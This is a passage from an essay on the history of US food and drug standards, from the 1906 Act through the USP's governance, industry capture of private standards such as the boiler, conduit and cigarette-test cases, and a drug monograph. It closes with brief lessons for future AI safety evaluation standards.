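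The dispute over preservatives had little to do with how much fat milk should contain. The chemists had left preservatives out of their first standards for this reason, and section 9 had a separate procedure for preservatives. Congress could have dropped that procedure and kept the rest of the section.

Some members may also have disliked officials controlling recipes. The House committee wrote in its report that the bill was not meant to make manufacturers produce "particular kinds or grades of foods". Mann similarly said of whiskey that Congress should let people know what they were drinking and leave the choice to them. But the same committee proposed section 9, so its members evidently thought that standards and free choice were compatible, though a firm that had read *Buttfield* might reasonably have disagreed.

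Industry opposition best explains why the provision was removed, but it doesn't explain why drug standards survived in the same Act. The most likely reason is that the two proposals carried different risks for the firms affected. Drug manufacturers could read their standards in a printed book, and the variation clause let them depart from those standards. Whiskey blenders were being asked to accept a definition that nobody had yet written, from a department whose chief chemist, Wiley, had already criticized blended whiskey. Wiley would also have helped write standards that his own Bureau enforced. This explanation is an inference from the two proposals and from who stood to lose by them.

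### Names in place of standards

The Act regulated food mainly through names. Under section 8, a manufacturer could sell a mixture under its "own distinctive name" if the name did not imitate another food's and the label gave the place of manufacture. The manufacturer could also label the food plainly as a "compound", "imitation" or "blend", though "blend" was reserved for mixtures of similar substances. Neither option was available for a food with a harmful added ingredient. Makers of proprietary foods could keep their formulas secret unless disclosure was necessary to prevent adulteration or misbranding.

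A member from Tennessee asked Mann about mills that added corn meal to wheat flour. Mann replied that they could sell the mixture if they marked it correctly, but could not sell it as wheat flour. This case was easy because everyone knew what wheat flour was.

Officials at first expected words like "imitation" to put buyers off and protect traditional foods. But a court could not decide whether a product imitated jam without a definition of jam, and the Act did not provide one. The labeling rule for food was also looser than the variation clause for drugs, because a food manufacturer who invented a distinctive enough name did not have to print anything about the recipe.

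In the first important case, in 1909, a jury found a product called Mapleine misbranded because its maker had falsely claimed that it contained something from the maple tree. But the judge had told the jury that a name was distinctive if it was fanciful enough to set the product apart from everything else, or if the public had come to use it for a clearly different substance. Other manufacturers could learn from this instruction to choose a name that did not suggest any particular ingredient.

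Seven years later the Coca-Cola Company tried to use its product's name as a defence against a more serious charge. The government had brought a case against syrup shipped from Atlanta to Chattanooga, alleging that it was adulterated with caffeine, about 78 milligrams to a glass. It also alleged that the syrup was misbranded because its name implied coca and cola when it contained no coca and little if any cola. The lower courts accepted the company's argument that caffeine could not be an "added" ingredient, since it was a normal part of a product known by its own name.

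The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *United States v. Coca Cola Co.* (1916). Justice Hughes pointed out that under the company's argument a manufacturer could put arsenic or strychnine in a food as long as the formula included it and the name was fanciful. Congress, he wrote, "did not make the proprietary article its own standard". The Court held that caffeine was an added ingredient and that a jury would have to decide whether it was harmful.

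Hughes also rejected the company's argument about the name. A seller could not call a mixture without chocolate or vanilla "Chocolate-Vanilla" merely because nobody had joined the two words before. A descriptive name became distinctive only if the public knew that the product lacked the ingredients the name described. The Court sent the case back for trial with the facts about the syrup's ingredients still in dispute, so Junod is mistaken in writing that it accepted "Coca Cola" as a distinctive name.

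The opinion confirmed that a purely arbitrary name could be distinctive if no other product used it. A manufacturer of a cheap but harmless food could therefore stay within the law by avoiding descriptive words.

### Enforcement without a legal definition

Greeley had predicted that judges would treat the chemists' standards as "persuasive if not authoritative". In practice, defence lawyers could cross-examine witnesses about them, and courts upheld some and rejected others. Suppose a dairy shipped milk with 2.9% fat to another state. A government chemist could prove the percentage, but the prosecutor then had to persuade a jury that milk ought to contain 3.25%. If the case concerned a drug with an official assay, the prosecutor did not have to make that second argument.

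Officials sometimes disagreed about what a food's name meant. In 1907 the Bureau of Chemistry prepared a decision that only fish from the coasts of Spain, France and the Mediterranean islands could be called sardines. Packers in Maine protested, and the Secretary of Agriculture consulted the government's fisheries experts. They replied that in trade the word had come to cover any small canned fish of the herring family. The Secretary adopted their view and required the label to state where the fish came from. Wiley thought this put commercial practice above the law, but the chemists' own principle was to follow established trade usage, and the Secretary's decision fit that principle at least as well as Wiley's position did.

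Policy on whiskey labels also changed. Attorney General Charles Bonaparte first supported a decision close to Wiley's position. Three cabinet secretaries later replaced it, and blends containing neutral spirit ended up with the much softer label "blended".

The chemists' standards had more success in the states. Mann had wanted a federal power partly to encourage states to adopt them, and some wrote them into their own laws without it. Wiley's successor, Carl Alsberg, reorganised the standards committee in 1914, and in 1919 the department published a new edition that replaced three of the earlier circulars. These standards guided federal inspectors but still did not bind federal courts.

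That guidance could achieve little against a determined manufacturer, as the case of jam shows. The committee's standard called for at least 45 pounds of fruit to every 55 pounds of sugar. The jam industry expanded during the First World War to supply the troops, and afterwards it had too many factories and competed on price. Meanwhile, a process for refining pectin, the substance that makes jam set, had enabled manufacturers to make jelly with no fruit.

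The Supreme Court's strong words about misleading labels in the 1924 apple vinegar case encouraged the Bureau. Its head, Charles Browne, told manufacturers that he would take no action against products with pectin and only 25 to 45 pounds of fruit if they carried a plain "compound" label, but few firms wanted to put that word on their jars.

One company instead invented the name Bred-Spred for a line of products that contained little fruit but were coloured and flavoured to resemble preserves. It sold them in expensive glass jars with pictures of fruit. The government argued that the pectin lowered the quality and concealed inferiority, and that Bred-Spred was an imitation of jam, but it lost in 1927 and again in 1931. The Department of Justice would not take the case to the Supreme Court, and the food officials recommended repealing the rule on distinctive names. By then other manufacturers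 were selling a weak vinegar as Salad Bouquet and a product with few peanuts as Peanut Spred.

### Congress returns to standards

Congress began to set legal standards for food one product at a time. In 1923 it wrote a national definition of butter into law. In 1930 the McNary-Mapes Amendment authorised federal standards for the quality and condition of most canned foods and for how full the can should be. It did not let officials define what a food was. Canned food that fell below the standard remained legal but had to carry the label "low quality but not illegal".

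Some of the pressure for these laws came from industry. Most canners opposed the quality grades that women's groups and home economists wanted on labels. But they also wanted protection from very cheap competitors, and McNary-Mapes gave them that. Established jam makers wanted a national standard too, because it would protect them from competitors such as the maker of Bred-Spred, but the Secretary refused to extend the amendment to food in jars. In 1933 jam makers adopted quality standards in one of the New Deal's industry codes, but two years later the Supreme Court struck down the system that enforced those codes.

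The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the government a general power to issue food standards. It abolished the rule on distinctive names and required foods to carry their common or usual names. Officials could define a food by its ingredients and set standards for quality and for filling containers wherever this would "promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers". Women's organisations had campaigned for these powers with few allies besides the jam industry.

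The first standards covered tomato products. They ended the long argument over benzoate of soda in ketchup by leaving it off the list of permitted ingredients. Standards for jam and jelly came next and were fairly easy to write, because cookbooks had called for roughly half fruit and half sugar for two centuries.

Even then a manufacturer could avoid the standard by labeling its product an imitation. A company sold "Delicious Brand Imitation Jam" with 25% fruit instead of the required 45%, and the FDA argued that Congress had meant to keep such products off the market. The Supreme Court ruled that the jam was legal if the word "imitation" was conspicuous. The ruling mattered less than the FDA feared because few firms wanted to use the word. The loophole that had helped Bred-Spred was more damaging because it let the seller choose an attractive name.

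### What a peanut butter standard cost

Government standards worked well for foods with a familiar recipe, but they were much harder to write when manufacturers disagreed about it or when officials used the standards to deal with a different problem.

At hearings that began in 1941 and resumed after the war, manufacturers asked the FDA to allow 27 new chemical softeners in standard white bread. Officials doubted that all 27 had been adequately tested for safety, but the law required them to argue on grounds of honesty and fair dealing. So they tried to prove that a softer loaf deceived shoppers into thinking it was fresher. In one test, four out of five women chose the softened bread as the fresher, and a statistician for the other side spent two days disputing what the result meant. The FDA excluded the softeners in 1950. Congress gave it a more suitable power in 1958, when it required manufacturers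 to show that new additives were safe before using them.

The FDA then turned to peanut butter. In 1940 it had told manufacturers that people understood the name to mean ground roasted peanuts, with or without a little salt. In 1959 it announced that some manufacturers had cut the peanut content of their products by as much as 20% and replaced the peanuts with cheaper oils. It proposed a standard of 95% peanuts and 5% optional ingredients.

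But many people preferred peanut butter that was sweeter and easier to spread. In 1961 the FDA lowered its proposal to 90% peanuts and allowed more sweeteners. The makers of Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan joined the dispute. The public hearing lasted twenty weeks and produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. By then the manufacturers were arguing over a difference of 3% in peanut content. A federal appeals court eventually upheld a standard of at least 90% peanuts and no more than 55% fat. The proceeding took more than a decade.

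Junod concludes that such strict standards wasted time and money and harmed both business and consumers. The peanut butter case is better evidence of the waste than of the harm. It was slow partly because a 1954 amendment had let any interested person start a standards proceeding, and because each company could challenge the others' evidence. The USP's committee could change a monograph without holding a trial, but a manufacturer who disliked its decision had no comparable right to be heard. The peanut butter standard still applied in 1994, when the same three brands developed lower-fat versions and the FDA told them to call the products "spreads" or apply for a change in the standard.

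A better argument against standards written as recipes was that they left shoppers less informed. The label of a standardised food had to list only its optional ingredients, while labels on other foods had to list every ingredient. From the 1970s the FDA relied more on full ingredient lists and nutrition labels, a return to truth in labelling but with much more information than the 1906 Act had required.

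### Drugs and food compared

| | Drugs, 1906 Act | Food, 1906 Act | Food, 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Private bodies of physicians and pharmacists | A committee largely of public chemists, with the Secretary's approval | Federal officials, after hearings if anyone objected |
| Legal force | Binding on drugs sold under an official name | Advisory in federal court, binding in some states | Binding on foods sold under a standardised name |
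| Opt-out | State the drug's own strength, quality or purity | Use a distinctive name, or the word "compound", "imitation" or "blend" | Use the word "imitation" |
| Coverage | Everything in the two books, though many entries had no assay | Foods the committee had reached | Foods the government chose, one at a time |
| Revision | By the private bodies, with automatic legal effect | By the committee, with no automatic effect | By formal proceeding, which could take years |

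In 1906, food and drug standards differed mainly in their legal force and the terms for opting out. Public chemists wrote precise limits for milk, but a federal prosecutor had to defend those limits in each case. Private bodies wrote the drug standards, and a prosecutor could rely on them without further argument wherever those standards included a usable test. A seller who opted out of a drug standard had to print the drug's real strength for the buyer, while Bred-Spred's maker could opt out of the jam standard without disclosing how little fruit was in the jar.

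Both systems were weak against a product with an invented name and a single maker, because no monograph covered a secret remedy and no standard covered Bred-Spred. The rule that Hughes applied to Coca-Cola did reach such products, because it depended on whether an added ingredient might injure health, not on the product's name. But Congress had set no test or limit for caffeine, and the experts disagreed about whether it was harmful, so the Court could only send the case back for a jury to decide.

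## Whose interests enter a private standard

The 1906 Act gave legal force to whatever the committees behind the two drug books decided, so anyone who could influence a committee could influence the law. Many people had reason to try, because a tighter limit could suddenly make a manufacturer's stock illegal and a looser one could let weak medicine reach patients. Capture, which is narrower than influence, means steering a rule or rule-maker towards the interests of those it is meant to constrain. For example, a manufacturer who proves that an official test gives wrong results has influenced the standard, but patients may be better off for it.

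### How an interest reaches the text

In the earlier hypothetical, a powdered root had to contain 10% of its active ingredient. A committee is now revising the entry, and a large manufacturer whose root usually contains 8% wants an easier standard.

If anyone can join and every member has a vote, a manufacturer could try to win the vote by enrolling its staff and encouraging friendly firms to do the same. Even if the membership is balanced, the people who attend may not be, because revising a standard takes years of meetings and correspondence. A company can treat the travel and staff time as a business expense, while a hospital pharmacist would have to pay the fare and find someone to cover the shift.

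The manufacturer may also have assayed thousands of batches when nobody else has assayed more than a few dozen. Without falsifying anything, it could hand over the results showing that 10% is hard to reach and not mention the supplier whose root reaches 11%. The committee's parent body also needs funding, and it may hesitate to offend whoever provides it.

The manufacturer could instead leave the 10% limit alone and argue for a different assay that also detects an inactive chemical relative of the ingredient. Root containing 8% of the ingredient would then test at 10%. This is the hardest route for an outsider to notice because the published limit does not change. A badly chosen test can also fail without anyone having influenced the choice, as when contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, passed the USP's tests in the 2000s.

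### Who wrote the Pharmacopoeia

Medical and pharmaceutical colleges and societies each sent up to three delegates to the USP Convention, and the delegates elected a Committee of Revision to write the Pharmacopeia. The United States Pharmacopoeial Convention's *Abstract of Proceedings* (1910) lists the committee that produced the edition in force when the 1906 Act passed. At full strength it had 25 elected members, 11 of them with medical degrees, which on paper was a fair balance between physicians and pharmacists.

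In practice the physicians did little of the technical work. Horatio Wood, the physician who presided over the Convention from 1890 to 1910, called their part in revision "very slight and comparatively unimportant". Joseph Remington, the pharmacist who chaired the committee, reported that the medical members had repeatedly declined to vote on assay processes and chemical tests because they considered these outside their competence. A prosecutor would later rely on those parts of the book. Remington thought the real defect was that everyone's vote counted equally on questions of detail, and he suggested giving the specialists on each subject two votes. In 1910 the delegates instead enlarged the committee to 50 and put an executive committee of 15 in immediate charge of revision.

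The list gives members' names and degrees but not their employers, so it understates the manufacturers' presence. A. R. L. Dohme, the committee's secretary, belonged to the family behind the Baltimore drug firm Sharp & Dohme. Charles Dohme, of the same firm, chaired the Convention's board of trustees. Edward Squibb's family owned E. R. Squibb & Sons. The accounts for 1900 to 1902 show about $164 paid to Sharp & Dohme under the heading of assays. The sum was too small to matter to the firm, but it suggests the committee relied on a manufacturer for some of its laboratory work or materials.

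The trustees also had considerable control over who could join. In 1910 the Convention gave places to two federal departments, the official agricultural chemists, the state and national food and dairy departments, the dentists and the National Wholesale Druggists Association. A delegate then moved to add the retail druggists' national association. The chair ruled him out of order because the constitution required five trustees to approve such a change and the journals to publish it three months in advance. Retail pharmacists could still attend through their state societies and colleges, but the wholesalers now had their own delegates.

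Attendance also affected who was elected. The nominating committee had proposed F. J. Wulling of Minnesota for the enlarged revision committee, but he had not traveled to Washington, and the chair ruled that an absent delegate could not hold office. After three ballots, his place went to Albert Plaut, a New York drug wholesaler, who beat a US Army officer by 125 votes to 97.

### Who paid for the book

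From 1900 to 1910 the Convention took in $124,491, of which $108,088, or about 87%, came from selling the Pharmacopeia. Authors and publishers paid another $2,716 to reprint its text. Before the new edition appeared in 1905, the Convention ran so short of money that its trustees, who were unpaid, borrowed $7,000, largely on their own credit. Members of the revision committee received honoraria, but one speaker in 1910 claimed that each had still spent hundreds of dollars of his own.

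That year a group of delegates proposed charging every member organisation $12 a year. The trustees proposed $50 or $75 a decade, with no seat for anyone who had not paid. Opponents objected that this would shut out many institutions as well as the federal departments. The Convention rejected it and told the trustees to set the price of the next edition high enough to cover the cost of revision.

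The Convention paid for the work through sales, so no single company financed it. This also gave the Convention an interest in how the law was enforced, and the delegates voted to ask federal and state inspectors to urge any druggist without a copy to buy one. Legal recognition did not bring a large increase in sales, though. The book sold nearly 40,000 copies in its first year, before the Act passed, and according to the trustees, later sales were not much higher than the previous edition's at the same stage.

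### The manufacturers' hearings of 1907

Remington recalled that once the Act passed, manufacturers found "their pocketbooks affected" and began studying the entries in the Pharmacopeia that concerned them. The committee held hearings for them, and in 1907 it published a supplement with 431 additions and corrections to a book that contained 1,297 articles, test solutions and assays.

The total overstates the change, since 157 of the corrections followed from other corrections. The substantive ones mostly made the standards easier to meet. The committee altered 83 physical constants, such as melting points and specific gravities, in nearly every case to allow a wider range or make the test less severe. It also replaced the word "absence" with "limit of" in 33 chemical tests, so that a salt could contain a stated trace of an impurity.

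The iron test is the best documented of these changes. Manufacturers explained that they made chemical salts by the ton and could not get glass or porcelain vessels large enough, so traces of iron got into the salts and were expensive to remove. The committee relaxed the test to allow 0.02% iron. Remington maintained that in every such case a sub-committee first ran its own experiments on salts from different manufacturers.

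The change to the iron test was probably not regulatory capture. The manufacturers gave a reason that an outside chemist could check, and the impurity did not make the salt unfit for medical use. The original test seems to have been written by people who had never run a chemical works. The other concessions are harder to judge because the only account comes from the man who granted them. He described a delegation from the manufacturers and a quick decision without "red tape", and he did not mention anyone who had come to argue for keeping a test strict.

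The hearings also changed what information was available to the committee. Before 1906, according to Remington, it had relied on a few public-spirited firms for data on large quantities of drugs, while most firms saw no reason to take the trouble. After the Act, he expected the next committee to have more data than it could use. Legal recognition had given manufacturers a reason to share what they knew, but also to share it selectively. Remington was not worried about this because, he argued, competitors would quickly expose a self-seeking manufacturer if the committee published its proposed changes. The delegates recommended that the committee publish an abstract of new and changed standards for comment before making them final.

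### The pharmacists and the National Formulary

The American Pharmaceutical Association had a more direct stake in the NF. It owned and sold the book, and its members made the mixtures the book described. When the 1906 Act recognized the NF, a trade association's recipes became a legal standard for its own members' work. The association kept the NF until the USP acquired it in 1975.

The USP offered little independent check on the association, because much the same people ran both. Nearly all the USP's trustees belonged to the association, and they held some meetings at its annual gatherings to save on travel. In 1910 the association sent the Convention a list of 32 proposed principles for the next revision, and Remington noted that many were accepted.

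Pharmacists disagreed among themselves, however, about which medicines to include. The association's New York branch wanted official standards for every non-proprietary medicine that druggists commonly stocked, even those that well-informed doctors thought useless. Its Washington branch and New York's state medical society wanted a much smaller book. The delegates first voted 95 to 47 to leave out rarely used substances and those of unproven value, then voted 123 to 40 to remove that restriction. The reversal appeared to favor the druggists, though a physician, Solomon Solis Cohen, had proposed it.

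Some physicians remained uneasy about the arrangement. The American Medical Association, according to USP's own history, questioned the book's special legal status when Congress was rewriting the law in the 1930s, but Congress kept that status.

### Wiley's two offices

Harvey Wiley held no office in the Convention when Congress passed the Act. He is not listed among its officers, trustees or revision committee for 1900 to 1910, although the delegates thanked him and his department for help with that decade's edition. In May 1910 they elected him president by 155 votes to 61, over the Chicago physician N. S. Davis. According to USP, he was president from 1910 to 1920 and the government's chief chemist from 1883 to 1912. He therefore held both posts for nearly two years, testing drugs against the Pharmacopeia for the government while presiding over the organisation that wrote it.

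Wiley told the delegates that he expected to be a figurehead. But the presidency brought a seat on the revision committee, and he recounts in his 1929 book that he chose to lead the work on essential oils, the fragrant plant oils used in medicines and flavourings. His Bureau had studied these oils for years as farm products. When the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson, learned that Bureau staff were working on the revision, he ordered them to stop because the solicitor had advised him that the work was illegal. By then it had cost $55. Wilson later told a congressional committee that the law gave him no authority to permit the work.

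There was a reasonable concern behind the order, though Wiley thought it petty and, over $55, it does look that way. An enforcer who helps write a rule can write it to suit the cases he wants to bring, as the whiskey blenders had feared Wiley would do with food standards. But government chemists were among the few people who knew enough to question a manufacturer's data and had nothing to sell. Another federal laboratory, run by the public health service, went on helping openly by measuring solubilities and melting points and publishing digests of criticism of the Pharmacopeia.

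### Whiskey and ergot

The USP dropped whiskey and brandy from its 1916 edition, while Wiley was president. Both had long been official medicines, and later editions restored whiskey. There is little evidence that Wiley was behind the removal, despite his quarrel with the blenders. He had a seat on the committee, but his 1929 chapter on the pharmacopoeia does not mention whiskey, and he would probably have mentioned a victory over the distillers.

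The episode also doesn't fit the usual meaning of capture, because the industry with the most to gain from a listing in the Pharmacopeia lost its listing. By 1916 many doctors doubted that whiskey had any medical use, temperance was a powerful cause, and many druggists disliked being treated as liquor dealers. Professional and moral opinion could easily have settled the matter without commercial pressure. Removing the entry also had limited practical effect. The 1910 Convention had asked for a statement that the book's standards applied only to medicinal uses, so the entry was never meant to govern whiskey sold as a drink.

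The ergot dispute involved commercial interests. Doctors used ergot, a fungus that grows on rye, to control bleeding after childbirth, and a weak batch could be fatal. In the late 1920s Howard Ambruster, who imported Spanish ergot, accused federal officials of admitting cheaper ergot from eastern Europe that fell below the USP standard, and of protecting the manufacturers who bought it. Henry Rusby, a pharmacy professor who had sat on the revision committee, supported him. A Senate committee heard the charges in 1930.

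If Ambruster was right, the manufacturers had captured the agency that enforced the standard. He wanted the official standard applied more strictly, so his main complaint was not about the committee that had written it. He also stood to gain, since strict enforcement would have removed the competition for his more expensive product. His charge may still be true, but the dispute is poor evidence that manufacturers controlled the text of the USP.

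### The USP today

The Convention now meets every five years and has several hundred member organisations, including universities, professional societies, trade associations, consumer groups and government bodies. Their delegates elect the trustees and the chairs of the expert committees that write the standards. The experts are volunteers, and many work for manufacturers. Under the USP's rules, they do not represent their employers, must disclose their interests and may not vote where they have a conflict. FDA staff take part in committees but do not vote.

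The Convention still funds itself largely by selling products and services to the people who use its standards. It sells the USP and NF as a combined publication, along with reference standards, which are physical samples of known quality that a laboratory tests alongside its own product. It also runs a paid verification programme for dietary supplements and other products. Some money has come from government. In 2013 the US Agency for International Development increased its funding for a USP programme on medicine quality in poorer countries to $110 million.

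These sales give the USP an incentive that its 1906 predecessor barely had. Whenever a monograph calls for comparison with a USP reference standard, manufacturers of that medicine become customers for the sample. Because the USP both writes a mandatory test and sells what the test requires, it has a conflict of interest that rules for individual experts do not cover. This does not prove that the USP has ever chosen a test in order to sell samples, and a shared reference does make results from different laboratories comparable.

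### A letter about a boiler valve

Two American court cases involved private standards used against a competitor. In each, the standard was set by a large, respected non-profit association whose codes many governments had adopted as law.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had more than 90,000 members and published a safety code for boilers. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the society's work. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a boiler safety device and won a customer from an established supplier, McDonnell & Miller. James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

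James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to the society to ask whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's would satisfy the code. The society passed the letter to the same chairman, who prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared the device unsafe. A full-time employee of the society signed the response, which went out on the society's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel asked the society for a correction, but it continued to meet resistance in the market even after the committee replied. Hydrolevel sued after James's part in drafting the original inquiry became public.

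The Supreme Court held the society liable, six to three, although the society had gained nothing from the letter. The majority reasoned that the society had lent its officials its reputation and was in the best position to stop them from abusing that reputation. If the society were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees' work.

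The interest entered after the boiler code was written, through an official-looking answer about what the code meant. The text itself had not changed, so a conflict-of-interest rule that covered only votes on the text would have missed it.

### Two hundred and thirty new members

The second case was about the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years. Until 1980, almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building, was made of steel. A manufacturer of plastic conduit, later named in the lawsuit as Indian Head, asked the association to approve its product. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

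Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, joined other steel interests in packing the meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone brought 155, including sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The companies paid over $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke.

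The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits it would have passed by more than two to one. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them.

A jury found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded $3.8 million, tripled under antitrust law. The jury also accepted that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was some scientific reason to worry that the conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, so the packed meeting may have reached the right answer, although most of the people whose votes decided it lacked the documents needed to follow the discussion.

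Allied argued that it was only lobbying, because so many states and cities adopted the code as law, and US antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government. The Court rejected this argument seven to two, pointing out that no government had given the association official authority and that some of its decision-makers had a financial interest in the result.

Under that reasoning, a competitor harmed by a legally recognized standard might find it harder to sue than Indian Head did, although the Court did not decide that question. Indian Head's damages covered only the harm the code caused through its own influence in the market, not the harm that followed from governments adopting it. The Court also repeated that people who urge a government to restrict trade are immune when the restriction results from valid government action. A law that names a private body and binds firms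 to its standards, as the 1906 Act did, gives that body something much closer to official authority.

### The cigarette test

In the boiler and conduit cases, one competitor tried to exclude another. Cigarette companies had less reason to fight each other over how to measure smoke, since a test that gave low readings suited all of them.

EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. A 2014 directive requires laboratories to measure these with methods published by ISO, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. According to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of Australian cigarettes, the ISO machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open. A more demanding method, developed in Canada, takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds with the holes blocked, as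 a smoker's lips and fingers may block them. It therefore draws about three times the volume per minute, without the fresh air that dilutes the ISO sample.

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 brands with the Canadian method and found tar levels 2 to 26 times higher than the manufacturers' ISO figures, nicotine 2 to 17 times higher and carbon monoxide 2 to 20 times higher. RIVM later measured every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands with a similar method adopted by the World Health Organization. *Smokers inhale more tar nicotine and carbon monoxide* reports that every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the limit for nicotine. Neither method gives the true dose, because no machine smokes exactly as a person does, but the choice of method determined whether nearly every cigarette on the market met the legal limits.

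The tobacco industry helped write the ISO methods, but how far it controlled them is disputed. Critics in a public health journal traced all the smoking-machine standards to a method that the industry had developed on its own in CORESTA, a research association. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, rejected their account and accused them of relying on a few selective quotations from company memos. The industry may also have known more about tar levels than the standard showed. Génération sans tabac's *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits* reports that Philip Morris had its own test in the 1970s, which gave tar readings three times as high as the current method's. Génération sans tabac is an anti-smoking group, so its report needs some caution.

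In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, together with 14 other organisations, asked the national product safety authority to enforce the limits on cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*, reports a mixed result. The court upheld the directive. An international tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, but the judges held that it does not forbid all industry participation, so the companies' role at ISO did not invalidate the rule. They also refused to consider the studies of the test submitted to them, because these were published after the directive was adopted.

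The campaigners did win on one point. The EU had never published the ISO methods in its Official Journal, so the methods bound the companies, which could get them through national standards bodies, but not the general public. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reports that the Rotterdam judges then found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes broke the limits and gave the safety authority six weeks to start enforcing the law properly.

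The authority and several tobacco companies appealed, and the victory did not last. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports a second ruling, in April 2026, that people must be able to read such standards free of charge, at the EU's expense if necessary. But the foundation had seen the ISO methods, so it could not rely on any others to have cigarettes withdrawn, and the campaigners lost their means of challenging the test. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the European standards bodies, welcomed the judgment and stressed that it left their copyright protection untouched.

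### When the safeguards work

Standards bodies can reasonably object to excluding interested firms, because those firms often have the knowledge a standard requires. In 1907 only a manufacturer could have told the committee what happens to a chemical salt made by the ton. Without industry members, the committee would have kept an iron test that was expensive to pass and protected nobody. The Supreme Court similarly said in the conduit case that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing it. The usual safeguards against such bias are balanced voting, disclosure, appeals and the threat of an antitrust suit.

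Balanced voting works only if every side can judge the question. The USP's physicians had 11 of the 25 seats but left the chemical tests to others. The fire association's expert panel approved plastic conduit, but a general meeting open to anyone who paid the fee overruled it. A consumer representative who could vote on an AI evaluation but had no means of running the test would be in much the same position as the USP's physicians.

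Disclosure helped Hydrolevel only after the letter had harmed the company, which sued once James's role became public. Indian Head's appeal failed because the board considered only whether anyone had broken a rule. An appeal body that could also consider whether the result was technically sound would have had a broader basis for its decision.

Antitrust law protects competition, and both successful plaintiffs were companies that could show lost sales. A smoker who inhaled more tar than the label suggested had no comparable claim. Remington's argument that competitors will expose a self-seeking manufacturer has the same limitation. They will if the change gives him an advantage over them. If a lenient test benefits the whole industry, none of them has much reason to object, and the cigarette method lasted for decades. A standards body set up by the leading AI developers would face both problems.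 A large developer might favour a test that only it could afford to run, which smaller ones would oppose, but all of them could be content with a test that rarely found a problem.

In the cigarette case, the challenge came from campaigners and the evidence came from a public laboratory that measured the products itself. The laboratory did not need the industry's cooperation, because anyone can buy cigarettes. A public laboratory can also test a released AI model from outside, but it usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

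## What a testable AI safety specification would need

A public laboratory with full access to an unreleased model would still have to decide what to measure, how to measure it and which results count as failures. A chemist checking a common drug doesn't face those decisions, because the USP's committees have already made them.

### A monograph taken apart

USP's *Acetaminophen* covers the painkiller that most of the world calls paracetamol. In the 2015 edition, the dried substance had to contain between 98.0% and 102.0% acetaminophen, and USP still uses that definition. The upper limit is above 100% because the measurement has some error.

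To test a sample, the chemist dissolves it and pumps it through a column that delays different chemicals by different amounts. A detector records a peak as each one emerges. If the main peak appears at the same time as the peak from a reference sample, the substance passes the identity test. The size of the peak gives the strength:

strength = (sample peak ÷ reference peak) × (reference concentration ÷ sample concentration) × 100%

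If the two solutions have the same concentration and the sample's peak is 99% as large as the reference peak, the result is 99% and the sample passes. The monograph also specifies the column, the flow rate and the detector's wavelength. To check the equipment, it requires repeated readings of the reference sample to have a relative standard deviation of no more than 1%, so a laboratory with an erratic machine can't produce a valid result.

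Impurities have their own limits. The strictest, 0.001% of the sample, applies to a chlorinated compound related to the drug. The limit is 0.005% for 4-aminophenol and 0.05% for each of three other named compounds. Each unnamed impurity must also stay within 0.05%, and the total within 0.1%. The limit on unnamed impurities gives some protection against unexpected ones, but only if this column separates them and this detector registers them.

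The last part of the entry is the reference material. Under USP's *Monograph Components*, a section of the book's general rules, only results obtained with the specified reference sample are conclusive. A new test that needs a new reference sample does not become official until laboratories can get one. Two chemists who disagree about a batch can therefore check their results against the same reference sample. An entry like this would have given inspectors in 1913, who had no tolerance limits for Seidlitz powders, nearly everything they needed.

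Like the standards of 1906, the monograph covers only what the drug contains, and the FDA deals separately with dangers such as liver damage from an overdose. The monograph is incomplete even on quality. According to USP's *FAQs*, each manufacturer is responsible for finding out which impurities its own process produces, since different ways of making the same drug can leave different impurities.

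### The heparin that passed

Hospitals use heparin to prevent blood clots in dialysis and surgery. Manufacturers extract it mainly from pig intestines. Its molecules vary in length and structure, so a chemist can't check it against a single formula. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019) that regulators therefore judged it mainly by its effect. The official assay measured how strongly a sample delayed clotting compared with a known control. Its users assumed that any contaminant would weaken the heparin enough for the batch to fail.

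Around the start of 2008, American dialysis patients began having sudden allergic reactions, some with a dangerous fall in blood pressure. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* describes recalls of heparin and heparin-coated medical devices, first in the United States and then in Europe. The recalls left American hospitals short of a drug they could not easily replace.

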